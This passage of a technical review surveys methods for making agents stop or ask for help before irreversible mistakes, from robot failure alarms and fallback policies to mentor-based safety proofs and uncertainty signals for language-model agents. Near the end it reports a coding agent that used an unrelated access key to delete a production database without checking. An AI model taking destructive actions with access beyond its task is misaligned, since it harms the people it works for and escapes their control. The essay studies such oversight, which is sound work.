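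The labels are also used to train a classifier to recognise irreversible states. The agent calls for help when the classifier's estimate that the agent's current state is reversible falls below 0.5. By design, this request comes after the agent has entered an irreversible state. It spares someone from watching a robot for hours in case it knocks its peg off the table, but it comes too late to prevent damage such as a broken vase. To use the classifier as a stop rule, an engineer would have to apply it to the state that a proposed action would lead to, before the agent acts.

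How well that would work is unclear. On a running-cheetah task, PAINT needed about 750 resets, roughly as many as a version that received the true label at every step, so the classifier was good enough for its original purpose. In the maze, though, the classifier labelled everything away from the route to the goal as irreversible, including places the agent could have left. That was convenient in the maze because the agent had no reason to visit those places, but in a stop rule the same mistake would cause false alarms.

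Xie and colleagues also prove that errors in the classifier cost the agent at most

2δ(R_max − R_min + ε) / (1 − γ)²

in value, where δ is the largest error on any state. With the same numbers as before, an error of just 0.01 allows a loss of 220, although the highest possible value is only 100. The guarantee therefore means something only if the classifier is almost perfect everywhere, including in states that nobody has labelled.

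*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2021) avoids labels by learning from the order of events. Xie and colleagues describe the method as training a network to predict whether a change from one state to another is more likely than the reverse. The network can learn that breaking a vase is permanent because vases go from whole to broken and never back, whereas doors open about as often as they close. When Xie and colleagues gave this method a similar rule for requesting help, it needed significantly more resets than PAINT on two object-handling tasks.

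Learning from order, unlike learning from labels, is skewed by what the agent tends to do. If the agent always walks from left to right, walking right will look irreversible. Both methods, like *Leave no Trace*, need irreversible events in their data.

### How much warning robots get

A more common approach is to predict failure within a fixed time. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained five networks to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would stay up over the next several steps. To be cautious, they averaged only the lowest 40% of the five estimates. They compared this predictor with SafeFall, an earlier one that triggers a protective response when a robot is about to fall.

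When the robot was shoved at random on flat ground, the critic warned of failures an average of 0.60 seconds (30 steps) ahead, compared with 0.24 seconds for SafeFall. On rough ground, the averages were 0.50 seconds for the critic and 0.34 seconds for SafeFall. These averages cover only the failures that each method predicted. The critic also missed fewer failures (8% on flat ground, compared with 17% for SafeFall).

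However, the critic had more false alarms on flat ground (7% compared with 2%), and a more sensitive alarm tends to go off earlier. Some of the extra warning may therefore come from a lower alarm threshold rather than better prediction. A fair comparison would set both methods to the same false-alarm rate. The error rates are also hard to reconcile with the accuracy in the same table, which is only about 60% for both methods. SafeFall also had less need for early warning, because a protective response can soften a fall that is already unavoidable.

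Training the critic to warn earlier can make it work less well. Of the horizons that Ju and colleagues tested, 25 steps, or half a second, worked best overall. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and interfered too much, and the robot sometimes fell more often. No amount of training can make the critic predict a random shove, because nothing in the robot's state reveals the shove before it happens.

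When the critic in their system classifies an action as unsafe, a filter adjusts the action, but the adjustment is smaller when the five networks disagree more. An ordinary stop rule based on disagreement would intervene more as disagreement increased.

Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *LM-X*, measured how much warning an alarm gave on real robots. LM-X is a vision-language-action policy that outputs a variance with each movement, estimating how far off the movement might be. The alarm responds to a sudden rise in this variance and goes off after three consecutive steps above a threshold. The threshold was set so that 10% of successful runs caused a false alarm. The average warning was 0.93 seconds when the policy had trained only on the task being tested, and 1.54 seconds when it had also been pretrained on more than 20,000 hours of robot recordings, including over 1,000 hours of failures.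 The warning grew on all seven tasks, although each average is based on only ten failures.

Those warning times are measured up to the moment when an annotator judged that the failure began. That moment is probably closer than the final crash to the last point at which the failure could be avoided, but nobody tested whether the robot could still have recovered. Lou and colleagues leave using the alarm to trigger a recovery for future work. An average can also hide late alarms. Warnings of 0.3 and 2.8 seconds average about 1.5 seconds, but a robot that needs a second to respond would prevent only one of the two failures. The share of failures that set off an alarm early enough for a given response delay would be more useful.

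The alarm also goes off during delicate steps that succeed. When one robot inserted a small part into a slot, the alarm came on while the robot aimed for the part and again as it began the insertion, then cleared once the part was in place. Stopping for a second look might be sensible at such moments, but the alarm alone doesn't show whether a step is failing or just difficult.

### The response delay

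Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, timed decisions on a robot's own computer. Their learned model took a median of 0.59 seconds to predict the consequences of 16 possible movements and rank them, while a separate set of fixed safety checks took 0.014 seconds. On the four-legged robot in Ju and colleagues' experiments, a 0.59-second delay would use up almost all of the average warning time on flat ground and exceed it on rough ground. So a slow but accurate model is better suited to choosing between plans than to emergency stops.

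Handing over to a person takes longer, since the person has to notice the alarm, understand the situation and decide what to do. The studies that measured warnings didn't time this handover. In the research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that people may respond too slowly to check every action before an agent takes it. Plaut proposes that the agent ask for help when it is uncertain and act cautiously until help arrives, for example by doing nothing or following a fallback policy. Help can then arrive after the last moment when the harm could be avoided, as long as the agent starts acting cautiously before that moment.

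Plaut also describes experiments by Trinh and colleagues (2024) and Czempin and colleagues (2026) in which a CoinRun agent could ask a mentor for help. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the right wall. The mentor later handed control back to the agent in the 2024 version but kept it for the rest of the level in the 2026 version.

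In the 2026 results, asking for help based on an ensemble did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. Two simpler rules did best. Under one, the agent asks when its most likely action has a low probability. Under the other, it asks with a fixed probability at every step.

The results plot average reward against how often the agent asked for help, so they don't show whether it asked before or after running past the coin. Asking at arbitrary moments worked, which suggests that the timing hardly mattered. Plaut points out that this rule works only because heading for the wall does no harm in CoinRun, so a mentor who takes over late can presumably still fetch the coin. If pursuing the wrong goal had been harmful, a rule that amounts to asking after a long time without success would often have triggered the request too late.

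### Holding still or backing away

The simplest fallback is to do nothing, but that isn't always safe. A walking robot may fall over if its motors freeze mid-stride. If a database migration halts after deleting the old table but before replacing it, every program that needs the table is left without it.

Even where holding still is safe, it may be a poor choice. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, simulated a robot arm carrying objects past a charged battery. A metal object that touches both terminals at once would cause a short circuit, so they counted a hazard whenever the object came within 20 millimetres of both. A filter looked three steps ahead and rejected movements that would bring the object too close. They kept the filter the same and changed only what the robot did after a rejection:

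| Fallback | Task success | Runs with a hazard | Steps on which the filter stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | none |
| Hold still | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreat | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Smallest correction that passes the filter | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| Closest acceptable movement from a fixed list | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

Task success was 28 percentage points lower when the robot held still than when it retreated, and holding still was not measurably safer. When the robot stayed in place, its policy presumably kept proposing the same movement and the filter kept rejecting it, which would explain both the lower success and the high number of interventions. Retreating moved the robot to a new position, from which the policy could often finish the task.

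The two gentler fallbacks had the opposite problem. They stayed as close as possible to the policy's original action, which kept the object near the edge of the danger zone, and it often ended up too close. Two other versions of the filter showed the same pattern, and in those, holding still reduced performance by about 30 points.

The choice of fallback also affects where to set the alarm threshold, because a weaker warning can justify a stop that causes less harm or delay. An engineer who has only tried holding still might conclude that the alarm is too sensitive, when the problem is the harm or delay caused by holding still.

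The filter in these tests used exact positions from the simulator, not a learned signal. Cao and colleagues also tested it with measurement errors, using a version that keeps the object away from each terminal separately. Independent errors of about 20 millimetres in the positions of the two terminals raised the hazard rate from 1.6% to 9.4%. An error of about 10 millimetres in the size of the carried object raised it to 12.0%. The size error was smaller but raised the rate more because it affects every distance at once, and when the robot underestimates the object's size, they all look safer than they are.

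Retreating worked well because there was free space behind the robot. A car on a motorway can't safely reverse, and an agent that has already sent half a batch of payments may have no safe state to return to.

### Fallbacks in order

Since no single response suits every situation, Zhong and colleagues arrange several in order. When none of the proposed movements passes the fixed safety checks, the robot works through this list until something succeeds:

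1. It stops, using a braking movement that engineers have verified in advance.
2. It recovers by reversing its recent movements until it reaches a state where some action passes the checks.
3. It replans, considering more movements over a shorter period.
4. It calls a person, who takes over by remote control.

This order puts the quickest response first and leaves the slowest until the robot has stopped. The robot must be able to stop, so one of the fixed checks rejects any movement that would leave it unable to brake safely. This method calculates the last moment at which failure can be avoided instead of predicting failure. In the staircase example, the robot would refuse the movement that carried it past the 2.5-metre mark, so it wouldn't need an alarm to go off in time.

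The calculation is only as accurate as the engineers' model of the robot and its surroundings. Zhong and colleagues, who work for a robotics company, note that it doesn't cover a transparent obstacle that the depth sensor misses or a load that lengthens the braking distance. Reversing returns the robot to its earlier position but doesn't put back anything the robot knocked over.

In 600 simulated runs per version, collisions occurred in 18% of runs with no checks, 11% with a simple check for collisions on the next step, and 4% with the full set of fixed checks. But the full set also raised the share of runs in which the robot got stuck from 12% to 17%. Adding the learned ranking reduced that share to 9% and collisions to 3%. In that complete system, 70% of recoveries succeeded and 12% of runs still needed a person. The fixed checks account for most of the gain in safety, and the learned ranking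 mainly helps the robot avoid getting stuck.

### When the repair fails

A correct, timely alarm may not help if the agent can't find a better action. In *SafeBranch*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied simulated household robots controlled by a vision-language model. In one comparison method, the model reviews each action it proposes and tries again if it judges the action unsafe. After a fixed number of retries, the robot carries out the last proposal even if the model still considers it unsafe. This method raised the share of tasks completed safely only from 3% to 7%.

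Their own method, which they use to collect training examples, shows how hard repairs can be. When the benchmark's rules detect a hazard, the researchers return the simulator to the step that caused it. A stronger model then explains the problem, and the agent proposes a new action. Although the alarm was correct by the benchmark's own rules and came with specific advice, 67 of 743 new actions were identical to the rejected ones. In 390 cases, the danger at that step depended on something that had happened earlier. The new attempt avoided the hazard in 255 of them, or 65%. (The researchers removed the failed repairs before training.)

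The rules also detected many of the hazards late. Of 853 alarms, 268 came before the dangerous action and 585 came only after the agent had finished the task and left a hazard behind, such as a running tap. Someone can still turn off a tap, but an irreversible action can be undone only in a simulator. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend studying irreversible hazards in simulation or stepping in before the action.

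Reviewing every step with the stronger model worked much better than self-review. In scenes with one extra object, it raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 5% without any review to 52%. But the agent completed fewer tasks overall, 76% compared with 90%, and Lee and colleagues attribute much of this loss to unnecessary warnings.

That is usually a good tradeoff for an irreversible step, as long as an unresolved warning blocks the action. If an agent runs out of retries before deleting a table, for example, it should leave the table in place.

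## Can stopping to ask for help be proved safe?

An agent that waits for approval before deleting the old table is safe only if it recognises which steps need approval. Several researchers have proved that a learning agent can do this where some mistakes are permanent, while asking for help less and less often. Most of the proofs require a mentor, meaning a person or trusted policy that the agent can ask what to do. They also rely on assumptions that an ensemble of neural networks doesn't meet.

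### Heaven or Hell

Suppose an agent faces two buttons it has never pressed. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other to a reward of 0 forever. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar example to show that no learning algorithm can solve it.

The argument compares two worlds that are identical except that the buttons are swapped. Before its first press the agent has no data, so it presses the left button with the same probability p in both worlds. It ends up in Hell with probability p in one world and 1 − p in the other. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more, so in one of the worlds the agent loses, on average, at least about 500 of the 1,000 points available over 1,000 steps.

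Better value estimates don't help, because even a well-calibrated ensemble would rightly disagree strongly about both buttons, and the agent would still have to press one. Pressing neither helps only if the agent already knows that waiting is safe, which it can't learn from the buttons.

Theorists measure such losses as regret, the total reward a reference policy would have earned minus the total the agent earned. An agent is usually said to learn successfully if its average regret per step shrinks to zero. In Heaven or Hell, one wrong press keeps the average regret near 1 forever. Kosoy points out that algorithms built to learn in very general environments explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter. To do better, an agent needs knowledge from outside its own trial and error.

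### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that gets this knowledge from a mentor and a very large set of world models. Each model predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. The agent gives each model a starting weight, called its prior, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so models that predict well gain weight.

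To choose an action, the agent takes the models with the most weight until together they hold more than a share β of the total. It values each plan by the worst result that any of these models predicts, and picks the plan with the best worst case. In this invented example, the agent has finished copying a database and considers two plans:

| World model | Weight | Value of deleting the old table | Value of keeping both tables |
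|---|---|---|---|
| The copy is complete | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The copy has small errors | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| The copy is useless and there is no backup | 0.12 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Keeping both tables corrupts the records | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0 |

An agent that maximised the average would delete the table, since deleting it averages 0.74 and keeping both tables averages 0.57. With β = 0.8, the pessimistic agent considers only the first two models and also deletes the table. With β = 0.95, it also considers the third model, so deleting has a worst case of 0 and the agent keeps both tables. With β = 0.98, it considers all four models. Both plans then have a worst case of 0, so the agent lets the mentor decide.

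This rule stops the agent based on disagreement, much like the pessimistic rule for Q-values. The agent stops when, for every plan, at least one plausible model predicts disaster, even if no single model predicts disaster for all of them. The agent also asks for help in order to learn. At each step it samples one world model and one model of the mentor according to their weights, then estimates how well the mentor would do in that world. If the result beats the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, the mentor takes the step.

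### Respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an unprecedented event, such as the first loss of all customer records. As the agent's pessimism β approaches 1, so does the probability that any given unprecedented event either never happens during the agent's lifetime or first happens through an action the mentor chose. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent or even be able to recognise it.

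The proof uses a pessimistic twin of the true world model, which makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Until the event happens, every observation is equally likely under both models, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. Under Bayes' rule, the true model's weight is also unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value, so the twin probably keeps enough weight to stay among the models the agent considers. Any plan that would cause the event at the next step then has a worst case of 0, so the agent prefers another plan or asks for help.

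The probability that this protection fails is at most

(1 − β) / (prior weight of the twin).

If the twin starts with a weight of one in a million, β must be at least 0.99999999 to keep the failure probability below 1%. The theorem therefore covers simple events much better than complicated ones if the prior favours simple models. It also covers good events, so an agent this cautious is as reluctant to cause an unprecedented success as an unprecedented disaster.

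The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The true world model is in the agent's set and starts with some weight.
- The set also contains the twin, which means that a program within the set's limits on time and memory can check whether an action causes the event.
- Real rewards never fall below some positive minimum, so the twin's 0 is worse than anything the agent will actually experience.
- The mentor doesn't cause the catastrophe. The theorem limits only what the agent does on its own.

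If the true model is missing, the step of the proof that keeps the twin in the set no longer holds. Weight can then shift from one wrong model to another, and a model that predicts the disaster may drop out of the set the agent considers. If the set is small, every model in it may also wrongly rate the fatal action highly, so even the worst-case estimate will be high.

If the agent's set of mentor models includes the mentor's real policy, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking falls to zero. It can also do better. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. But Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long this takes, and nobody could run the agent with a realistic set of models.

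### Imitating only what every model allows

A follow-up paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), describes an agent that uses no rewards and only copies a demonstrator. The agent keeps a weighted set of models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the highest-weighted models assigns to it. These minimum probabilities usually total less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help.

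Suppose one model expects the demonstrator to approve a deletion 70% of the time and refuse it 30% of the time, while another expects 40% and 60%. The agent uses the lower probability for each action, so it approves 40% of the time, refuses 30% of the time and asks for help the remaining 30%. If the models agreed exactly, it would never ask. Because the probability of asking measures the disagreement, nobody has to choose a threshold at which disagreement triggers an alarm, but someone still has to decide how unlikely a model must be before the agent ignores it.

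Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event would be unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, its probability stays limited when the imitator acts instead. They also ran a toy simulation of a travel agency whose clients quit if its restaurant recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models of the demonstrator. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, about 4% of the steps on which a client needed a recommendation, and no client quit. But the initial models included the demonstrator's true policy, as the theorem requires.

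*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies the idea to agents that seek reward but are penalized for departing from an imitator, as language models are in RLHF. An ordinary Bayesian imitator keeps such an agent from taking actions that the imitator knows the demonstrator would never take. A pessimistic imitator follows the stricter principle "Don't do anything I might never do". The agent must then be able to refuse to act, so a person may have to stay on call.

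### When asking less often is fatal

A Bayesian agent needs a set of models that includes the true one, and enough computing power to weigh them all. In 2024, Plaut and colleagues replaced both requirements with an assumption about similarity. In their setting, the agent sees an input at each step and either acts or asks a mentor for help. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and multiplying these probabilities gives the agent's chance of getting through all T steps. Regret here is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

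The assumption is called local generalization. If μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe on input x, and m(x) is the mentor's action there, then for any other input x′

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

This means that reusing the mentor's answer from a similar situation is almost as safe as getting a new one. If L is 1 and the situations are 0.01 apart, the old answer adds at most one percentage point to the risk. Plaut gives the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimetres wide, which usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, the assumption would fail if the spots were described only by their width. A better description would place the two spots far apart.

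Plaut and colleagues prove that avoiding catastrophe is impossible in general, even with local generalization. If the agent's rate of asking falls to zero, its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 100% in the worst case, even though the mentor would never cause one. Their proof divides the inputs, which are random numbers between 0 and 1, into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about any other.

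Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and only 1,000 questions, with L = 1. At least 9,000 sections never get an answer, so the agent has to guess in them and is wrong about half the time. A wrong guess carries a risk of only 1 in 40,000 on average, so no single step would look alarming. But after about 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent has only roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of getting through all the steps safely.

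### When the mentor's policy is learnable

The sections make the task impossible because they allow the mentor's policy to be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues also prove a positive result for policies that come from a known, learnable class. One measure of learnability is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the policies in a class can produce every possible pattern of two actions. The class of rules that approve everything above some cut-off has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can approve the lower of two inputs and refuse the higher. The policies in the impossibility proof have a VC dimension equal to the number of sections, which grows without limit.

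If the VC dimension is finite and the inputs aren't too concentrated in one place, both the total regret and the rate of asking approach zero as the number of steps grows. (A stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, covers inputs that an adversary chooses one by one.) The algorithm has two parts:

1. It keeps a weight on each candidate policy, asks the mentor at random from time to time, and lowers the weights of policies that the answers contradict. One of the better candidates then proposes an action.
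2. Before taking that action, it looks for the most similar past input on which the mentor chose the same action. If even that input is too far away, it asks.

The first part limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the second limits how much each mistake can raise the risk of catastrophe. If the agent makes 200 mistakes, L is 1 and the nearest matching answer is always within 0.0001, the mistakes add at most 200 × 0.0001 = 2% to that risk.

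The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so matching a mentor that would eventually cause a catastrophe gives little assurance of safety. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no safe mentor.

### Irreversible worlds with infinitely many states

In the 2024 setting, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe, so a safe agent would succeed even if it did nothing useful. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to agents that must also earn reward in an environment with irreversible actions, infinitely many states and no resets.

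Regret here is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, where both start from the same state and each continues from the states its own actions lead to. Some earlier work compares the two only on the states the agent reaches. Under that comparison, an agent in Hell incurs no regret, because no action there is better than any other. Under the new definition, its regret over T steps is T − 1.

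Local generalization now means that if the agent reuses the mentor's answer from a similar state, the probabilities of the possible next states change by at most L times the distance between the two states. The agent asks the mentor for help when the current state is farther than a set threshold from every state in which it has seen the mentor choose the proposed action.

Plaut and colleagues show that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense also earns nearly as much as the mentor in this setting. An irreversible mistake can lose at most all the reward, so the regret is at most T + 1 times the total added risk. That risk shrinks as T grows, so the average regret per step does too. Plaut and colleagues describe this as the first such guarantee for irreversible environments with infinitely many states.

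The price depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

Dividing by T gives the average per step. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limits work out as follows:

| Dimensions | Limit on the share of steps with a question after a million steps | Steps needed to bring the limit down to 10% |
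|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

This is because the mentor's answers have to cover the space of states. Covering a line at intervals of 0.1 takes about 10 points, but covering a ten-dimensional cube that finely takes about 10 billion. An older result for environments where every mistake is recoverable has the same exponent, so the need for so many questions seems to come more from the number of dimensions than from irreversibility. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so for an agent that works from raw images, the theorem guarantees almost nothing within any realistic time. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with recorded mentor decisions could reduce the number of questions considerably.

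### Delegating to a sane adviser

Kosoy's earlier method avoids the problem of dimensions by assuming a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes how the world works and how an adviser behaves. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a fixed period. Before each action, it checks the other hypotheses it hasn't discarded. If the adviser has zero probability of taking that action under at least one of them, the agent delegates the step to the adviser.

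This check keeps the agent safe because Kosoy assumes that the adviser is "sane", meaning that it never enters a trap and has at least some small probability of taking the best action. Any action that the adviser might take is therefore safe. The adviser doesn't have to be good at the task, since even one that acts at random counts as sane if every action is safe. The agent can still approach the best possible reward, whereas Plaut and colleagues only guarantee that it gets close to the mentor's reward.

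Delegation becomes rare because the agent learns something each time it delegates. If its hypotheses differ on whether the adviser would ever take an action, watching the adviser helps settle the question. With N equally likely hypotheses, the agent can learn at most ln N nats in total, which limits how often it needs to ask.

The guarantee weakens quickly as hypotheses are added. Regret is measured from 0 to 1, and the limit on it grows as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, but shrinks only as the fourth root of 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With 100 hypotheses and the other factors left out, the limit drops below 1 only if the agent plans more than a trillion steps ahead. Sanity is also a strict condition for a person to meet. Someone with a one-in-a-million chance of typing a fatal command "might take" that action, so the agent could learn to treat the command as safe.

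| | Cohen and Hutter | Kosoy | Plaut and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks when | every plan is disastrous in some plausible model, or the mentor might do much better | some hypothesis gives the adviser no chance of taking the action | it has not seen the mentor take the action in any similar state |
| What it needs in advance | sets of world models and mentor models that include the true ones | a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth | a learnable class that includes the mentor's policy, and exact distances between states |
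| Reward it approaches | at least the mentor's | the best possible | the mentor's |
| Main obstacle | computation | number of hypotheses | number of dimensions |

### Stopping without a mentor

If no mentor is available, another assumption has to break the symmetry of Heaven or Hell. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, assume that the agent can always either abstain for a reward of 0 or commit to a policy it has already learned. Committing earns a positive reward on a fully familiar input, and the reward falls by at most L for each unit of distance from that input. At distance 2 with L = 3, the agent therefore can't lose more than 6 by committing.

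Their algorithm tries the policy only within a limited distance of the familiar input and always abstains beyond it. Within that distance, it stops trying the policy in any region where the results are clearly bad. The permitted distance grows with the number of steps the agent expects to take, because more steps can make up for a larger loss. If the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the average regret shrinks to zero, though it again depends exponentially on the number of dimensions.

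Liaw and Plaut also prove that caution isn't enough when all of an agent's inputs are far from familiar ones. The policy might earn a reward of 1 everywhere or lose an enormous amount, and the agent can't find out which without risking the loss. The only safe choice is then to abstain forever, even if that gives up a large reward. The guarantee also assumes that abstaining is harmless, which isn't true for a robot that freezes mid-stride.

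### What a neural ensemble lacks

An ensemble of value networks that uses its lowest estimate to decide when to stop resembles Cohen and Hutter's agent, but it considers far fewer explanations. The Bayesian agents start with every candidate explanation and discard those that the data contradict. An ensemble of five networks has only five candidates, all from the same training process, and none of them has to be close to the truth.

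The ensemble also has no member that is accurate on familiar steps and predicts disaster on every unprecedented one. Such a network would fit the training data, but ordinary training gives no reason to expect one. Random prior functions may produce a low estimate by chance. If each of five members independently had a 10% chance of giving an unfamiliar fatal step a low value, all five would miss it 59% of the time. With fifty members the figure would be 0.5%, but only if their errors were independent.

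Disagreement among value estimates could replace the distances that Plaut and colleagues' algorithm uses. Disagreement grows with distance from the data in Young's linear models, but this isn't guaranteed in deep networks. The algorithm needs exact distances, so the theorem doesn't apply to a detector that is only usually right.

Exact distances wouldn't be enough either if the agent's description of its situation left out something important. Two database migrations that delete data can look identical to an agent that doesn't check for backups, even if only one database has a backup. The mentor's approval of one deletion would then seem to apply to the other at a distance of zero, which violates local generalization for any L. The proofs also assume that the agent sees the full state and that the mentor answers before anything else happens, and neither assumption holds for a robot that is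 already falling.

Plaut considers it an open question whether standard novelty detectors measure anything like the distance the theorems require. The CoinRun experiments with a moved coin are discouraging, since asking for help based on an ensemble did no better than asking at random. Plaut suspects that the change was too subtle for such detectors. The coin is small, so moving it hardly alters the image, even though it changes where the agent should go.

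## Do these signals work for language-model agents?

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted a real production database, as in the example used so far. The database belonged to PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. Jer Crane, the company's founder, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026). The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access key in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletion of any volume in the account. The volume held the production data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

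Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026), Mahmoud Abdelwahab of the cloud provider Railway confirms the command and reports that Railway later recovered all the data.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. Because the agent wrote this after the outcome was known, it doesn't show that a detector could have caught uncertainty beforehand. The agent may well have been confident when it sent the command, and neither account includes any measure of its uncertainty before then.

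Railway's remedy, which doesn't depend on such a measure, is to delay every deletion made through its programming interface by 48 hours, as its website already did. A deletion can now be stopped up to two days after the command, which leaves time for even a slow check by a person.

Without a built-in delay, the agent needs a rule for when to stop, and researchers have tested several uncertainty signals that could trigger a stop. The signals give some indication of which runs will fail, but they are much worse at showing when to step in. Nobody seems to have tested a value ensemble for this purpose.

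### What replaces the ensemble

A language-model agent usually has no ensemble and chooses its next command by generating text, without estimating the value of each option. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that a deployed language model is a single set of weights. Any measure of disagreement between models is then always zero, even if the model lacks the knowledge it needs. Researchers can build an ensemble with less compute by training several small add-ons for one model, but most use other signals.

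The cheapest signal comes from token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Sequence probability multiplies the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. Perplexity corrects for length by taking the inverse of their geometric mean, so 1 means complete certainty. In this invented example, the model gives every token in a command a probability of 0.99, except that in two of the commands it gives the database's name only 0.5:

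| Command | Sequence probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens, doubtful name | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 100 tokens, doubtful name | 0.18 | 1.02 |
| 100 tokens, no doubtful name | 0.37 | 1.01 |

The long command without a doubtful name has a lower sequence probability than the short command with one, so it wrongly looks more uncertain. Perplexity ranks these two correctly but is nearly the same for the two long commands, even though one of them may target the wrong database.

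Another option is to sample several answers and check whether they agree. For question answering, researchers group the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same. Lin and colleagues note that this is harder for actions, because whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences. Changing one word in a deletion command can change which database it affects, and commands with very different wording can delete the same database.

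An engineer can also ask the agent how confident it is. This works even when the model's token probabilities are hidden, but the answers may hardly vary. In one set of experiments in *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on the Gemma model reported a confidence of 1.0 at 86% of its steps, so no threshold can separate those steps from one another.

A separate model can judge the agent's work instead. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) uses the judge's uncertainty about each step of a maths solution as the signal. However, running a judge takes time and money, and several judges may make the same errors.

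The method in *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026) therefore calls a critic only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. As with pausing the database migration, the expected benefit depends on how likely it is that something is wrong. This probability is unknown, so the method uses the agent's own ambiguity as a stand-in. As a result, it will not call the critic when the agent is confident but mistaken.

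### The nearest tests of a learned value

No published study appears to test an ensemble of value estimates or reward models as a stop rule for a language-model agent that uses tools. The related work discussed in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) uses reward ensembles to limit reward hacking, choose training data and adapt to different preferences. That work doesn't show whether disagreement would stop an agent before an irreversible step such as deleting a database table.

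In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a single learned value as a signal for a language model to stop writing. They trained a small network on the model's internal activations to predict, at each token, the probability that the final answer would be correct. The model stops when this probability falls below the value of giving up. For example, if giving up is worth 0.3 because a stronger model can take over the question, the model stops when its chance of a correct answer is 20%.

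On a set of hard maths problems, the model Phi-3 got 16% right. When the rule abandoned nine answers in ten, 64% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the alternatives. Davidov and colleagues prove that the rule never does worse on average than finishing every answer, provided the value estimate is perfect. But the experiment doesn't test whether disagreement can prevent irreversible mistakes, because the rule uses only one value estimate and a wrong maths answer does no lasting damage.

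Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, come closer to irreversible steps. Their controller, SURE-Act, chooses what kind of move an agent makes next: asking the user, looking something up, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. To train it, they saved a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points. From each point they made the agent try every permitted kind of move for one turn, then let it carry on alone. A small language model learned from the 3,115 outcomes to score each move by

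predicted success − λ × predicted interaction cost − η × predicted critical error.

A critical error is an irreversible action that the environment accepts without the required authorisation. The parameter λ weights cost, and η weights critical errors.

In the training data, critical errors occurred in 3.7% of the runs that continued from an irreversible move and 4.3% of those that continued from a question to the user. The comparison is rough because an irreversible move was available at only about a fifth of the decision points. But it makes sense that a single question offers little protection, since the agent can still make the unauthorised change a few turns later.

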